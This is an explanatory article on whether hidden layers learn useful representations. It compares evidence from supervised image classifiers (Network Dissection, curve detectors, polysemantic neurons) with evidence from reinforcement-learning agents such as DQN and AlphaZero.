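# Do hidden layers learn useful representations? The evidence from supervised networks and from reinforcement learning

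## What it means for a hidden layer to learn a useful representation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. A training procedure adjusts all the weights together until the final output is right, without anyone specifying what the hidden layers should compute. Researchers in representation learning study what the hidden layers encode as a result, for example whether some part of them tracks whether a photograph contains a wheel or how safe a king is on a chessboard.

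Most of the evidence comes from supervised networks, which developers train to match a given target for every input, such as an image's label or a text's next word. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts an agent's weights according to the rewards that follow its actions. Learned features had already succeeded in vision and speech when Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) asked, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, whether similar techniques would help an agent that sees only the pixels of a video game. Their agent outscored earlier learning methods on six of seven games, but game scores measure the agent's output and don't show what its hidden layers encode.

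### Why the right output does not fix the hidden layers

Layer l of a network computes h_l = f_l(h_(l−1)), where h_0 is the input x and f_l usually multiplies h_(l−1) by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. The numbers in h_l are the layer's activations for that input. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) splits the network at a chosen layer into a representation map R, from the input to the activations, and a task map T, from the activations to the output, so the whole network computes T(R(x)). The intermediate representation is the way those activations encode information about the input. A feature is a property of the input that a single unit or a direction in the layer's activations tracks.

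Training on the output constrains the combination of R and T but leaves much freedom in each. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed this exactly for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, where the output is W₂W₁x. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, the two changes cancel. Every input still gives the same output, but the hidden activations change from W₁x to QW₁x. They chose weights that made the hidden activations for a set of items trace the outline of an elephant, in a network that still solved its task perfectly. They then took a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits, and reshaped its activations into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted class in the training set.

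Multiplying by Q changes what individual units respond to, and it can change which inputs have similar representations in the layer. A linear readout can still recover the same information, because if a row of weights v recovers some property from h, then vQ⁻¹ recovers it from Qh. Multiplying by Q therefore affects the analysis of single units more than it affects decoding from the whole layer.

Training favors some of the equivalent solutions over others. For linear networks, Braun and colleagues proved that the training data uniquely determine the similarity structure of the solutions with the smallest weights, and also that of the solutions that best withstand noise in the weights. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noise in the input guarantees such structure. Task-related structure in a hidden layer therefore depends partly on how the network was trained, not only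 on whether it gets the answers right. This is one reason to doubt that findings from one kind of training automatically apply to another.

Ordinary training can also produce hidden units that look disorganized. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search that evolves image-producing networks, and the other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. Each network takes only a pixel's position as input, so the response of every hidden unit can be drawn as an image. The evolved network had largely separate parts for separate aspects of the picture, while the trained network split single concepts across disconnected parts and mixed unrelated concepts together. These are toy networks that each produce one image, and it is a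 hypothesis that large models have the same problem.

### Two training signals

A supervised classifier with weights θ gives the correct label y some probability p_θ(y|x). The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_θ(y|x), and training moves the weights in the direction

∇_θ log p_θ(y|x).

At the output, training pushes the score of the correct class up in proportion to 1 − p_θ(y|x) and the score of every other class k down in proportion to p_θ(k|x). With 1,000 classes, each image yields 1,000 corrections. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to carry these corrections back through the hidden layers, which receive no other training signal.

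An agent has no correct action to compare with. Its policy π_θ(a|s) gives probabilities over actions a in a state s; the agent samples an action and rewards follow, perhaps much later. The policy-gradient estimator, as *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) writes it, adds up over the steps of an episode the terms

Â_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

and averages over episodes. The advantage Â_t is a single number, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. Apart from that number the expression is the supervised one, with the action taken in place of the label. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016), in *Loss is its own Reward*, called reward an "impoverished signal" for training a whole network, since in many tasks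 it is both rare and late.

Image classification allows a direct comparison between supervised learning and learning from reward. A network sees an image x of a handwritten digit, guesses its label, and receives a reward of 1 if it guesses the correct label y and 0 otherwise. The average policy gradient for that image is ∇_θ p_θ(y|x), which equals p_θ(y|x) ∇_θ log p_θ(y|x). This is the supervised gradient multiplied by the probability that the network already guesses right. The multiplier is ninety times larger for an image the network gets right 90% of the time than for one it gets right 1% of the time. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) reports this experiment on MNIST, a standard set of digit images. A modified update that moves weight from well-solved images to harder ones closed roughly half the gap between the plain policy gradient and supervised training. The gain remained when the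 network made many guesses per image, so sampling noise does not fully explain it. Learning from reward therefore weights examples differently from supervised learning, even when the reward is immediate and the task takes a single action.

Many agents learn a value function instead of a policy, or alongside one. Mnih and colleagues trained a network Q_θ(s,a) to estimate the discounted sum of future rewards after action a in state s, by steps in the direction

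[r + γ max_a′ Q_old(s′,a′) − Q_θ(s,a)] ∇_θ Q_θ(s,a).

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, γ a discount factor, and Q_old the same network with earlier weights. The bracket compares an output with a target, as in supervised regression, except that the target contains the network's own earlier estimate, which is called bootstrapping. Supervised targets are fixed, but these change as the network learns, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats this moving target as the method's central difficulty. The training data also change. If the agent rates "left" as the best action, its next training examples will come mostly from the left of the screen, until its estimates change and the examples shift to the right. Mnih and colleagues reduced this problem by storing past experience and training on random samples of it.

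### Ten bits for an image, one bit for a game

Suppose a network must choose among 1,000 classes and initially gives each the same probability. The correct label then carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of information. The essay *bits per sample* explains that, in general, a label carries −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network had given it. Labels therefore carry less information as the network improves. At p = 0.5, a label carries 1 bit.

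Now let an agent make 80 moves in a game and learn only whether it won. If it wins with probability p, the result carries on average −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits. That quantity peaks at 1 bit when p is one half, which is roughly where an agent stays if it plays against a copy of itself. For an agent that wins one game in a hundred, the figure is 0.08 bits. Even at the peak, one bit has to serve 80 decisions, which comes to 0.0125 bits per decision, about 800 times less than the image's label at the start of training. (Allowing draws raises the ceiling to 1.58 bits per game, which hardly changes the picture.)

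*LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, proves a limit on how much information about the reward function a policy-gradient update can carry. In the simplest version, the update after an episode is the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's actions, multiplied by a single number, the advantage. Given the current policy and the training history, only the advantage depends on the reward function, so the update cannot carry more information about that function than the advantage does, however large the network. In one of the company's experiments, a language model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits. Training an add-on with about 3 million parameters worked as well as retraining the entire model.

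This limits what the outcome can reveal about the reward, but it does not determine what the hidden layers learn, because they can also absorb information about other things. The update vector has a component for every weight and depends on all 80 positions that the agent saw, while the result of the game sets only the vector's sign and size. Experiments are needed to tell whether thousands of such updates produce useful features of the positions. Bit counts are also misleading in supervised learning. If someone assigned the 1,000 labels to images at random, each image's label would still carry 10 bits but would not help the network classify a new image.

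Thinking Machines limit the proof to policy gradients and note that an agent trained to predict its own observations could extract far more information from each episode. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post marked as speculative, argues that a few relevant bits can be more useful than many irrelevant ones, since a reward bears directly on the task and most next-word targets do not. That argument concerns language models that have already learned a great deal from text. The post treats the shortage of bits as a serious handicap for agents that start from random weights, as most game-playing agents do.

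### Decodable, used, reusable

Studies differ in what they mean by a "useful" representation. A property is decodable from a layer if a probe, a small model trained on the layer's frozen activations, can predict it. A property is used if the network's behaviour depends on it. Researchers test this by intervention, changing the activations or weights that carry the property and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. A layer is reusable if it helps on another task, for instance by letting a new output layer learn from fewer examples.

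It is easy to build a feature that a probe can decode but the network does not use. For example, one can add a hidden unit whose incoming weights compute some property of the input and set its outgoing weights to zero. A probe can then decode the property from the hidden layer, even though the unit cannot affect the output.

Trained models can encode information that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. A probe nevertheless recovered the tense of new sentences from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The same kind of model trained on equally many pairs of mixed tense gave 82.9%. Much of the information came from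 pretrained word vectors, since the probe's accuracy was only about 61% when the researchers trained a model of this type from random word vectors instead. They inferred from the design of the task that the models did not use tense, but did not test this by intervening on the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still classes decodability as correlational evidence, because a layer can hold information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use.

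A network can also use a representation to a greater or lesser degree. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found chess positions in which a network's middle layers contained the winning move, but the last layers favoured a safer one. Information about future moves still affected the output in these positions.

Decodability should be compared with an untrained baseline, the same measurement made on a network with random weights, because such a network already keeps a lot of information about its input. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, could decode the colour of objects perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an image network. With pictures of large letters composed of small ones, they could decode either letter with more than 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. Training the network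 to recognise one property made that property easier to decode, unless accuracy was already at its maximum. The other properties became harder to decode than before training but stayed above chance. A probe that beats chance on a trained network may therefore have found information that training partly erased. The baseline also matters for reuse, since random weights are sometimes nearly as good a starting point for a new task as weights trained on a large image collection.

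### Why AlphaZero is a borderline case

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from random weights and the rules. Researchers have since looked for human chess concepts in its hidden layers, but the way AlphaZero was trained complicates using their findings as evidence about learning from reward.

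For each position the network outputs move probabilities **p** and a value v, its estimate of the result. A tree search uses both to explore possible continuations, and the number of times it visits each move gives a second, usually better, set of probabilities **π**. The program plays a move according to **π**. When the game ends with result z (−1, 0 or 1), training reduces the loss

(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖².

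The first term uses the result of the game as a regression target for every position. The middle term is cross-entropy, the loss used to train classifiers, with the search's probabilities in place of a human label, and it contains no scalar advantage. The last term only keeps the weights small. Leela Chess Zero, the engine that Sandmann and colleagues studied, is trained the same way.

The search targets carry much more information than the game's result. If a position has 30 legal moves, the network rates them all equally, and the search selects one, the target carries log₂ 30, or about 5 bits. Over 80 such positions, the targets carry nearly 400 bits, while the result alone carries about one. The extra information comes from computation, because the search applies the exact rules of the game to look ahead. An agent learning only from its score lacks this resource.

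This is arguably still reinforcement learning, because no human supplies a target, and the targets and the data both change as the program improves. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that the search's visit counts approximate the solution of a policy-optimisation problem like those other reinforcement-learning methods solve, so fitting the network to them is a way of improving the policy. But the hidden layers still learn from a full set of target probabilities at every position, much as they would in a supervised network. Rich features in an AlphaZero-style network therefore show that a network can acquire them without human labels, but they are weaker evidence that reward alone would have produced them. Agents that learn only from policy gradients or bootstrapped values test that more directly.

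## What single units respond to in image classifiers

The most direct way to study a hidden layer is to find which inputs activate a single unit. Researchers have done this most thoroughly in convolutional networks that classify photographs. A unit in a convolutional layer applies one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the layer below. This produces a grid of activations, called an activation map, with high values where the image matches the unit's pattern.

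### Two ways to find what activates a unit

The simpler method is to run a large collection of images through the network and keep the patches that activate the unit most. If the top nine all show dogs' faces, the unit probably responds to dogs' faces. The images are real, but things that occur together in photographs are hard to separate. A patch with a dog's face also contains fur and a dark round nose, and either could be activating the unit.

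The alternative is to construct an image. Let a_k(x) be the activation of unit k on image x. Starting from random noise and holding the weights fixed, gradient ascent repeats the step

x ← x + η ∇_x [a_k(x) − λR(x)].

The gradient gives the change to the pixels that raises the bracketed expression fastest, η is the step size, and R(x) penalises images unlike photographs, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) applied the idea to small networks in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. On large classifiers, gradient ascent without a penalty tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but contains nothing recognisable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got recognisable pictures partly by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly at each step, so that only patterns that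 still activated the unit after those changes remained.

Optimisation adds only what raises the activation, so it can separate a cause from the things that usually accompany it. The price is that the picture depends on the choice of penalty and shows only one of the possibly many ways to activate the unit. (On some game-playing agents the method has produced hardly any readable pictures at all.)

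### From edges to objects

Modern interest in these questions dates from AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In that year's ImageNet competition, its top five guesses left out the correct label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

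The 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer apply directly to pixels, so each can be shown as a small colour picture. Most are stripes with a particular orientation and spacing, which respond to edges, and the others are blobs of colour. The network was split across two processors with few connections between them. In every run, whatever the starting weights, the filters on one processor were mostly coloured, while those on the other mostly did not depend on colour.

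Edge filters are weak evidence about what classification teaches a network. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties*, obtained similar filters from a model trained only to reconstruct patches of photographs using few active units. Such filters suit photographs in general, which is also why they transfer so well between image tasks.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied higher layers. They took a unit's strongest activation, set all the others in the layer to zero, and passed the signal backwards through the network to the pixels, using the same filters in reverse. Pooling layers keep only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so the researchers recorded where each one had been and put the signal back there. They showed the results beside the nine image patches that had activated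 the unit most. The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures such as meshes and to lettering, the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varied poses. For one fifth-layer unit, the backward pass highlighted the grass behind the objects in the nine patches, which otherwise seemed to have nothing in common.

Dog-face units are obviously useful to a classifier that must tell dog breeds apart, but object units can also form in a network trained without object labels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) showed this in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They trained a network with AlexNet's architecture on about 2.4 million images, each labelled only with one of 205 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom". To find the region each unit depended on, they made thousands of copies of an image, covered a different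 small patch in each, and noted where the covering changed the activation. Online workers then described what the regions had in common. Lower layers mostly responded to simple elements and textures, but many units in the last convolutional layer responded to objects, including beds, ceiling lamps and people. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how well the object distinguishes scenes than with how often it appears, so the scene task, and not only the contents of the images, seems to have shaped the features.

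Training a network on scene names alone produced a bed detector, which is useful because beds help the network recognise bedrooms. This is still the clearest example in supervised vision of what "useful" means here.

### Network Dissection

Human descriptions of what units respond to are slow to collect and hard to compare between networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the matching of units to concepts in *Network Dissection*, using more than 60,000 images in which people had marked the location of about 1,200 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes.

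For each unit k they first find a threshold T_k that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. They enlarge the activation map to the size of the image and keep the pixels above T_k, which gives a mask M_k(x). If L_c(x) is the set of pixels that people marked as concept c, the score is the intersection over union,

IoU(k,c) = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

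A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. The method counts a unit as a detector for concept c if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, it labels the unit with the highest-scoring one.

The 0.04 threshold is lax in one sense, because if the mask and the concept have equal areas, only about 8% of the highlighted pixels need to lie on the concept. But if each covers 0.5% of the pixels, random placement would put only 0.5% of the highlighted pixels on the concept, so the overlap is about fifteen times chance. Large concepts are also harder to match. If a concept covers an eighth of all pixels, even a mask lying entirely inside it can't score above 0.04. A label from this method therefore means that the unit responds to the concept much more than to other things, which is a weaker claim than that it finds every instance.

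Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels against human judgments, using the version of AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They kept the units for which raters agreed on a human-written description, then asked whether the automatic label described the image patches that activated the unit most strongly.

| Convolutional layer | Units with an agreed description | Automatic labels accepted | Human labels accepted by a second group |
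|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 71% | 91% |

Most matches in the first layers were to colours and textures, while objects and parts became common in the fifth. The automatic labels were worst for patterns with no everyday name, such as a stripe at a certain angle. Even in the fifth layer, people did not agree on a description for about a quarter of the units.

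In the same work, Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are more meaningful than mixtures of units. Mixing a layer's units, as Braun and colleagues' matrix Q does, loses no information. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had argued in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) that random mixtures looked just as meaningful as single units, judging by the images that activated them most. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the fifth layer, so that each new unit was a weighted sum of all the old ones, and repeated the count. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by about 80%. Partial rotations reduced it by less.

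So training had lined up many features with individual units. This is probably because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which makes the units' axes different from other directions. But batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's activations during training, reduced the number of matches considerably, though the networks still performed well at their task.

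### Removing units

These results concern what activates a unit, but a unit can respond to beds without the network using that response. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) deleted units from image classifiers and found that those most selective for one class mattered no more to overall accuracy than units with no clear preference.

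However, removing a unit that matters for only one class in 365 can ruin accuracy on that class while barely changing overall accuracy. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) therefore measured the loss of accuracy for each class separately. It used VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, trained on 365 kinds of scene. Units in the network's last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

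They ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one alone hurt recognition of a given scene. For ski resorts, the top four units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The full network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, on a balanced test where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top four units reduced this to 64.0%. Removing the top twenty reduced it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead removed the other 492 units, the network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy.

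By the standards set out earlier, these features are both decodable and used by the network. It recognises a ski resort largely from snow and mountains, which is roughly how a person would explain it. The experiment doesn't rule out that the units also respond to things their labels don't describe, since removing a "snow" unit removes its response to those things too.

### How a curve detector is built

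Removing units shows what later layers depend on, but explaining where a feature comes from requires reading the weights beneath it. The most detailed attempt to do this looked at curve detection in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image classifier. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies ten units in one of the model's early layers. Each unit responds to curves facing a particular direction, and together the ten cover all directions.

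Gradient ascent on the units' activations produced pictures of curves, and the photographs that activated each unit most contained curves of the same orientation. Computer-drawn curves with nothing else in the image also activated the units. When the researchers rotated a curve, one unit's response faded as its neighbour's grew. They also hand-labelled hundreds of images spanning the full range of one unit's activations. The images that activated it strongly almost always contained curves, while those that activated it weakly often contained something else.

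*Curve Circuits* (2021), by the same group, traces the computation back to the pixels, through five layers and about 50,000 weights. The first layer has edge filters like AlexNet's. The next layers combine them into cleaner lines and then into short, rough curves. A curve detector has positive weights from line and rough-curve units where their orientation follows the arc it detects, and negative weights where it conflicts with the arc. A straight line therefore excites part of the filter and inhibits the rest. The ten detectors have nearly the same weights, rotated to different orientations.

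Finally, the group wrote a short program that set all these weights by hand, with no training, and the resulting units responded to curves much as the learned ones do. This is about the best evidence one could ask for that the group understood the feature. But the result covers only ten units out of thousands, all in an early layer, and curves have a simple geometry, unlike a category such as "dog".

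### Pictures that mislead

Evidence from pictures is easy to cherry-pick. A paper can print the twelve most striking units from a layer of 512, and the top nine patches for each unit show only its strongest activations. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that most activated a direction in a language model suggested one clear concept in one dataset and a different one in another. The hand labels for the curve detectors address this selection problem for one feature. Network Dissection partly addresses it by scoring every unit, although its masks also cover only the strongest activations.

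In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-Based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved for simplified networks that Zeiler and Fergus's backward pass mostly recovers the input image. They also found that it gives sharp pictures even when the weights are random. So a crisp dog's face in such a picture partly reflects the dog in the photograph. The finding that the top patches all contained dogs doesn't depend on the backward pass.

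Pictures optimised by gradient ascent help people predict what will activate a unit, but ordinary photographs help more. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed people reference images for a unit of InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People were right 82% of the time with optimised pictures and 92% with ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks in which they could choose a unit's optimised picture without changing the unit's behaviour on photographs. They had to alter those networks deliberately, but they also found that an unaltered InceptionV1 processes optimised pictures quite differently from photographs through most of its layers.

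### Units with several meanings

Some units are hard to describe because they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers call these units polysemantic. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) presented the best-known example, a unit in a late layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation for why one unit responds to several unrelated features was superposition. A layer with n units has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but if n is large it has vastly more that are almost perpendicular. If most features are absent from most inputs, a network could give each feature one of these directions and tolerate a little interference. Each unit would then respond to a nearly arbitrary mix of many features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron (the usual term for a unit in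 language model research) is not a natural unit for human understanding. Anthropic's researchers instead trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations using a much larger set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. For some years, most work on interpreting language models took this approach.

In 2026 several groups returned to studying individual neurons. They work on transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP layers. Attention layers move information between words, and the hidden units of the MLP layers are the neurons these groups study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*,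 arguing that the field, including the circuits group, had misread its founding examples.

*Zoom In* had shown a car feature that appeared to spread into a set of dog units, as if stored there for later use. Cammarata reports that no later unit reads the combination back out. The cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which Cammarata blames on faults in the architecture and weak visualisation tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

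This is hard to reconcile with an earlier measurement. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave people a task like Borowski's for nine vision models, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Both results may be right, because Cammarata's percentage is the judgement of a researcher who studied the network for months, while Zimmermann's team measured the success rate of people who were new to the networks and saw a few images. It would be useful to repeat their test on the redesigned network.

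Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The estimate depends on the thresholds used, as Cammarata warns, and on what counts as one job. In Cammarata's example, a neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Their shared history in training is a good reason not to call the grouping arbitrary, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might well count two meanings.

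Predicting what activates a neuron is a stricter test than labelling it. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a larger Qwen model. Using only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), much as gradient ascent produces images that strongly activate a unit. Descriptions worked best for strong activations, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

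In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what a neuron contributes rather than what activates it. An active MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the running state that later layers use. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated in meaning, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that single neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, so the contributions also have the expected effects.

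Even so, whole models remain hard to interpret. Tigges and colleagues could silence the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied while raising the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if each of those neurons had a clear description, the list would be far too long for a person to check. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people currently understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Clean neurons also don't rule out superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something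 like it in the running state between layers, where the need for compression is greater.

### Fractured features

Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw a skull, and called the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". The 2026 results are evidence against the entanglement, at least for MLP neurons, but not against the fracture. Each of the disconnected parts that handle one concept could have a clear label, so better descriptions of neurons don't remove this difficulty.

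When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the evolved skull network, some changes opened the mouth or closed an eye and left the rest of the face intact. Comparable changes in the trained network warped the picture in ways that did not correspond to its parts. If a network computes the two halves of a face separately, nothing keeps them symmetrical once its output moves away from the one image it was trained to draw.

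One reply is that sharing features doesn't help a network memorise a single picture, but greatly helps a classifier sort a million photographs. The curve detectors partly support this. Ordinary gradient descent produced ten of them with the same orderly wiring, and many later units build on their output. But InceptionV1 had to learn that wiring separately for each of the ten orientations, because its design had no built-in rule that a rotated curve is still a curve. Bau and colleagues' ski-resort experiment can't settle which description fits large classifiers better, since removing a snow unit would damage a fractured network too. A better test would alter the snow feature for one class and check whether every other class that involves snow changes with it.

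## What single units respond to in game-playing agents

Researchers have studied the hidden layers of game-playing agents much less than those of image classifiers, and at first they studied whole layers more than single units. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues extended their Atari agent, by then called a deep Q-network (DQN), to 49 games. For Space Invaders, they mapped its last hidden layer to see which screens the network represents as similar.

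### Maps of the last hidden layer

The layer has 512 units, so every screen gives a point in a space of 512 dimensions. A method called t-SNE arranges the points on a flat map. It turns the distances between activations into a weight p_ij for each pair of screens, which is large when the two are close. For positions y_i and y_j on the map it computes a second weight q_ij, proportional to 1/(1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²), and moves the points to reduce

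Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij).

A pair contributes most when p_ij is large and q_ij is small, so the method gives much more weight to keeping neighbours together than to preserving the distances between separate clusters.

Mnih and colleagues mapped two hours of the agent's play together with half an hour of a person's. The two sets of points overlapped and had similar structure, so the representation also covered screens that the agent's own play had not produced. Most neighbours on the map looked alike, but some looked different and had similar expected rewards. That similarity in rewards is weaker evidence than it seems, because some sorting by value follows from the architecture once the network predicts values well. The network computes the value of each action as a weighted sum of the 512 mapped activations, so states with very different values can't have nearly the same activations.

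Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, mapped 120,000 states per game for DQNs playing Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They coloured the points by game properties such as the ball's position or the remaining oxygen. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, three clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. Once the tunnel was open, play moved to other clusters, which differed in whether the ball was above or below the bricks. Another cluster came from an emulator bug that lets the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this cluster as a sign that the representation follows the game's dynamics and not only the pixels. But its screens also look unusual, with a ball above an unbroken wall, and have high values, so either fact could explain the cluster.

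Seaquest gives better evidence. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and collects divers, and surfacing without a diver costs a life. Only a few pixels show whether a diver is on board, yet states with a diver formed their own clusters. But the agent's value estimates did not rise when it had a diver, and it never collected more than two. In Pacman, the states in each cluster shared a pattern of remaining bricks and a location in the maze, as pixel similarity alone would produce.

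These maps were also not compared with maps from untrained networks. McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, using a simulated robot arm learning to pick up an object. States with similar rewards lay close together in trained networks but not in an untrained network that received camera images, which suggests that training had organised the layer. But another untrained network received compressed codes that a separate model had learned from images without any reward, and its layer was about as orderly as a trained network's. The order in a map can therefore come from the input.

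Atari games make it particularly hard to tell whether an agent groups scenes by appearance or by meaning, because the same scenes recur almost unchanged. A later study of semantic clustering, the grouping of inputs by meaning, therefore used Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. In these games, two situations can look different but call for the same response. The researchers built a clustering module into the agent and reported groups of scenes with a shared meaning. This is a better test, although the module takes part in training and so may help create the groups it finds.

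### Comparing training algorithms

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) presents a collection of agents trained with seven algorithms on 55 games. Nearly all the agents have the same three convolutional layers. Two of the algorithms used policy gradients and three learned values. The other two were evolutionary. They tried random changes to the weights and favoured those that scored well, without computing gradients through the network.

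The first-layer filters of the gradient-trained agents sometimes resembled edge detectors, but were never as crisp as those in image classifiers. Such and colleagues suggest that Atari screens are too simple to require crisp edge detectors. In Venture, where DQN and the policy-gradient method A2C often failed to learn, their filters looked more like random weights. Evolved agents had irregular filters even when they scored about as well as the gradient-trained agents.

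Each agent receives the latest four frames of the game at once. Gradient-trained agents had larger weights on the newest frame, while evolved agents did not. So two networks trained on the same reward can reach similar scores with different first layers, depending on how the training algorithm uses the reward.

The researchers also watched activations during play and found a single unit that responded to submarines in Seaquest. The unit was in the third convolutional layer of an agent trained with Ape-X, a refined version of DQN. To check this, they collected the image patches that activated the unit most, and the patches showed submarines. They found no such unit in the evolved agents, whose activity seemed to be spread over more units.

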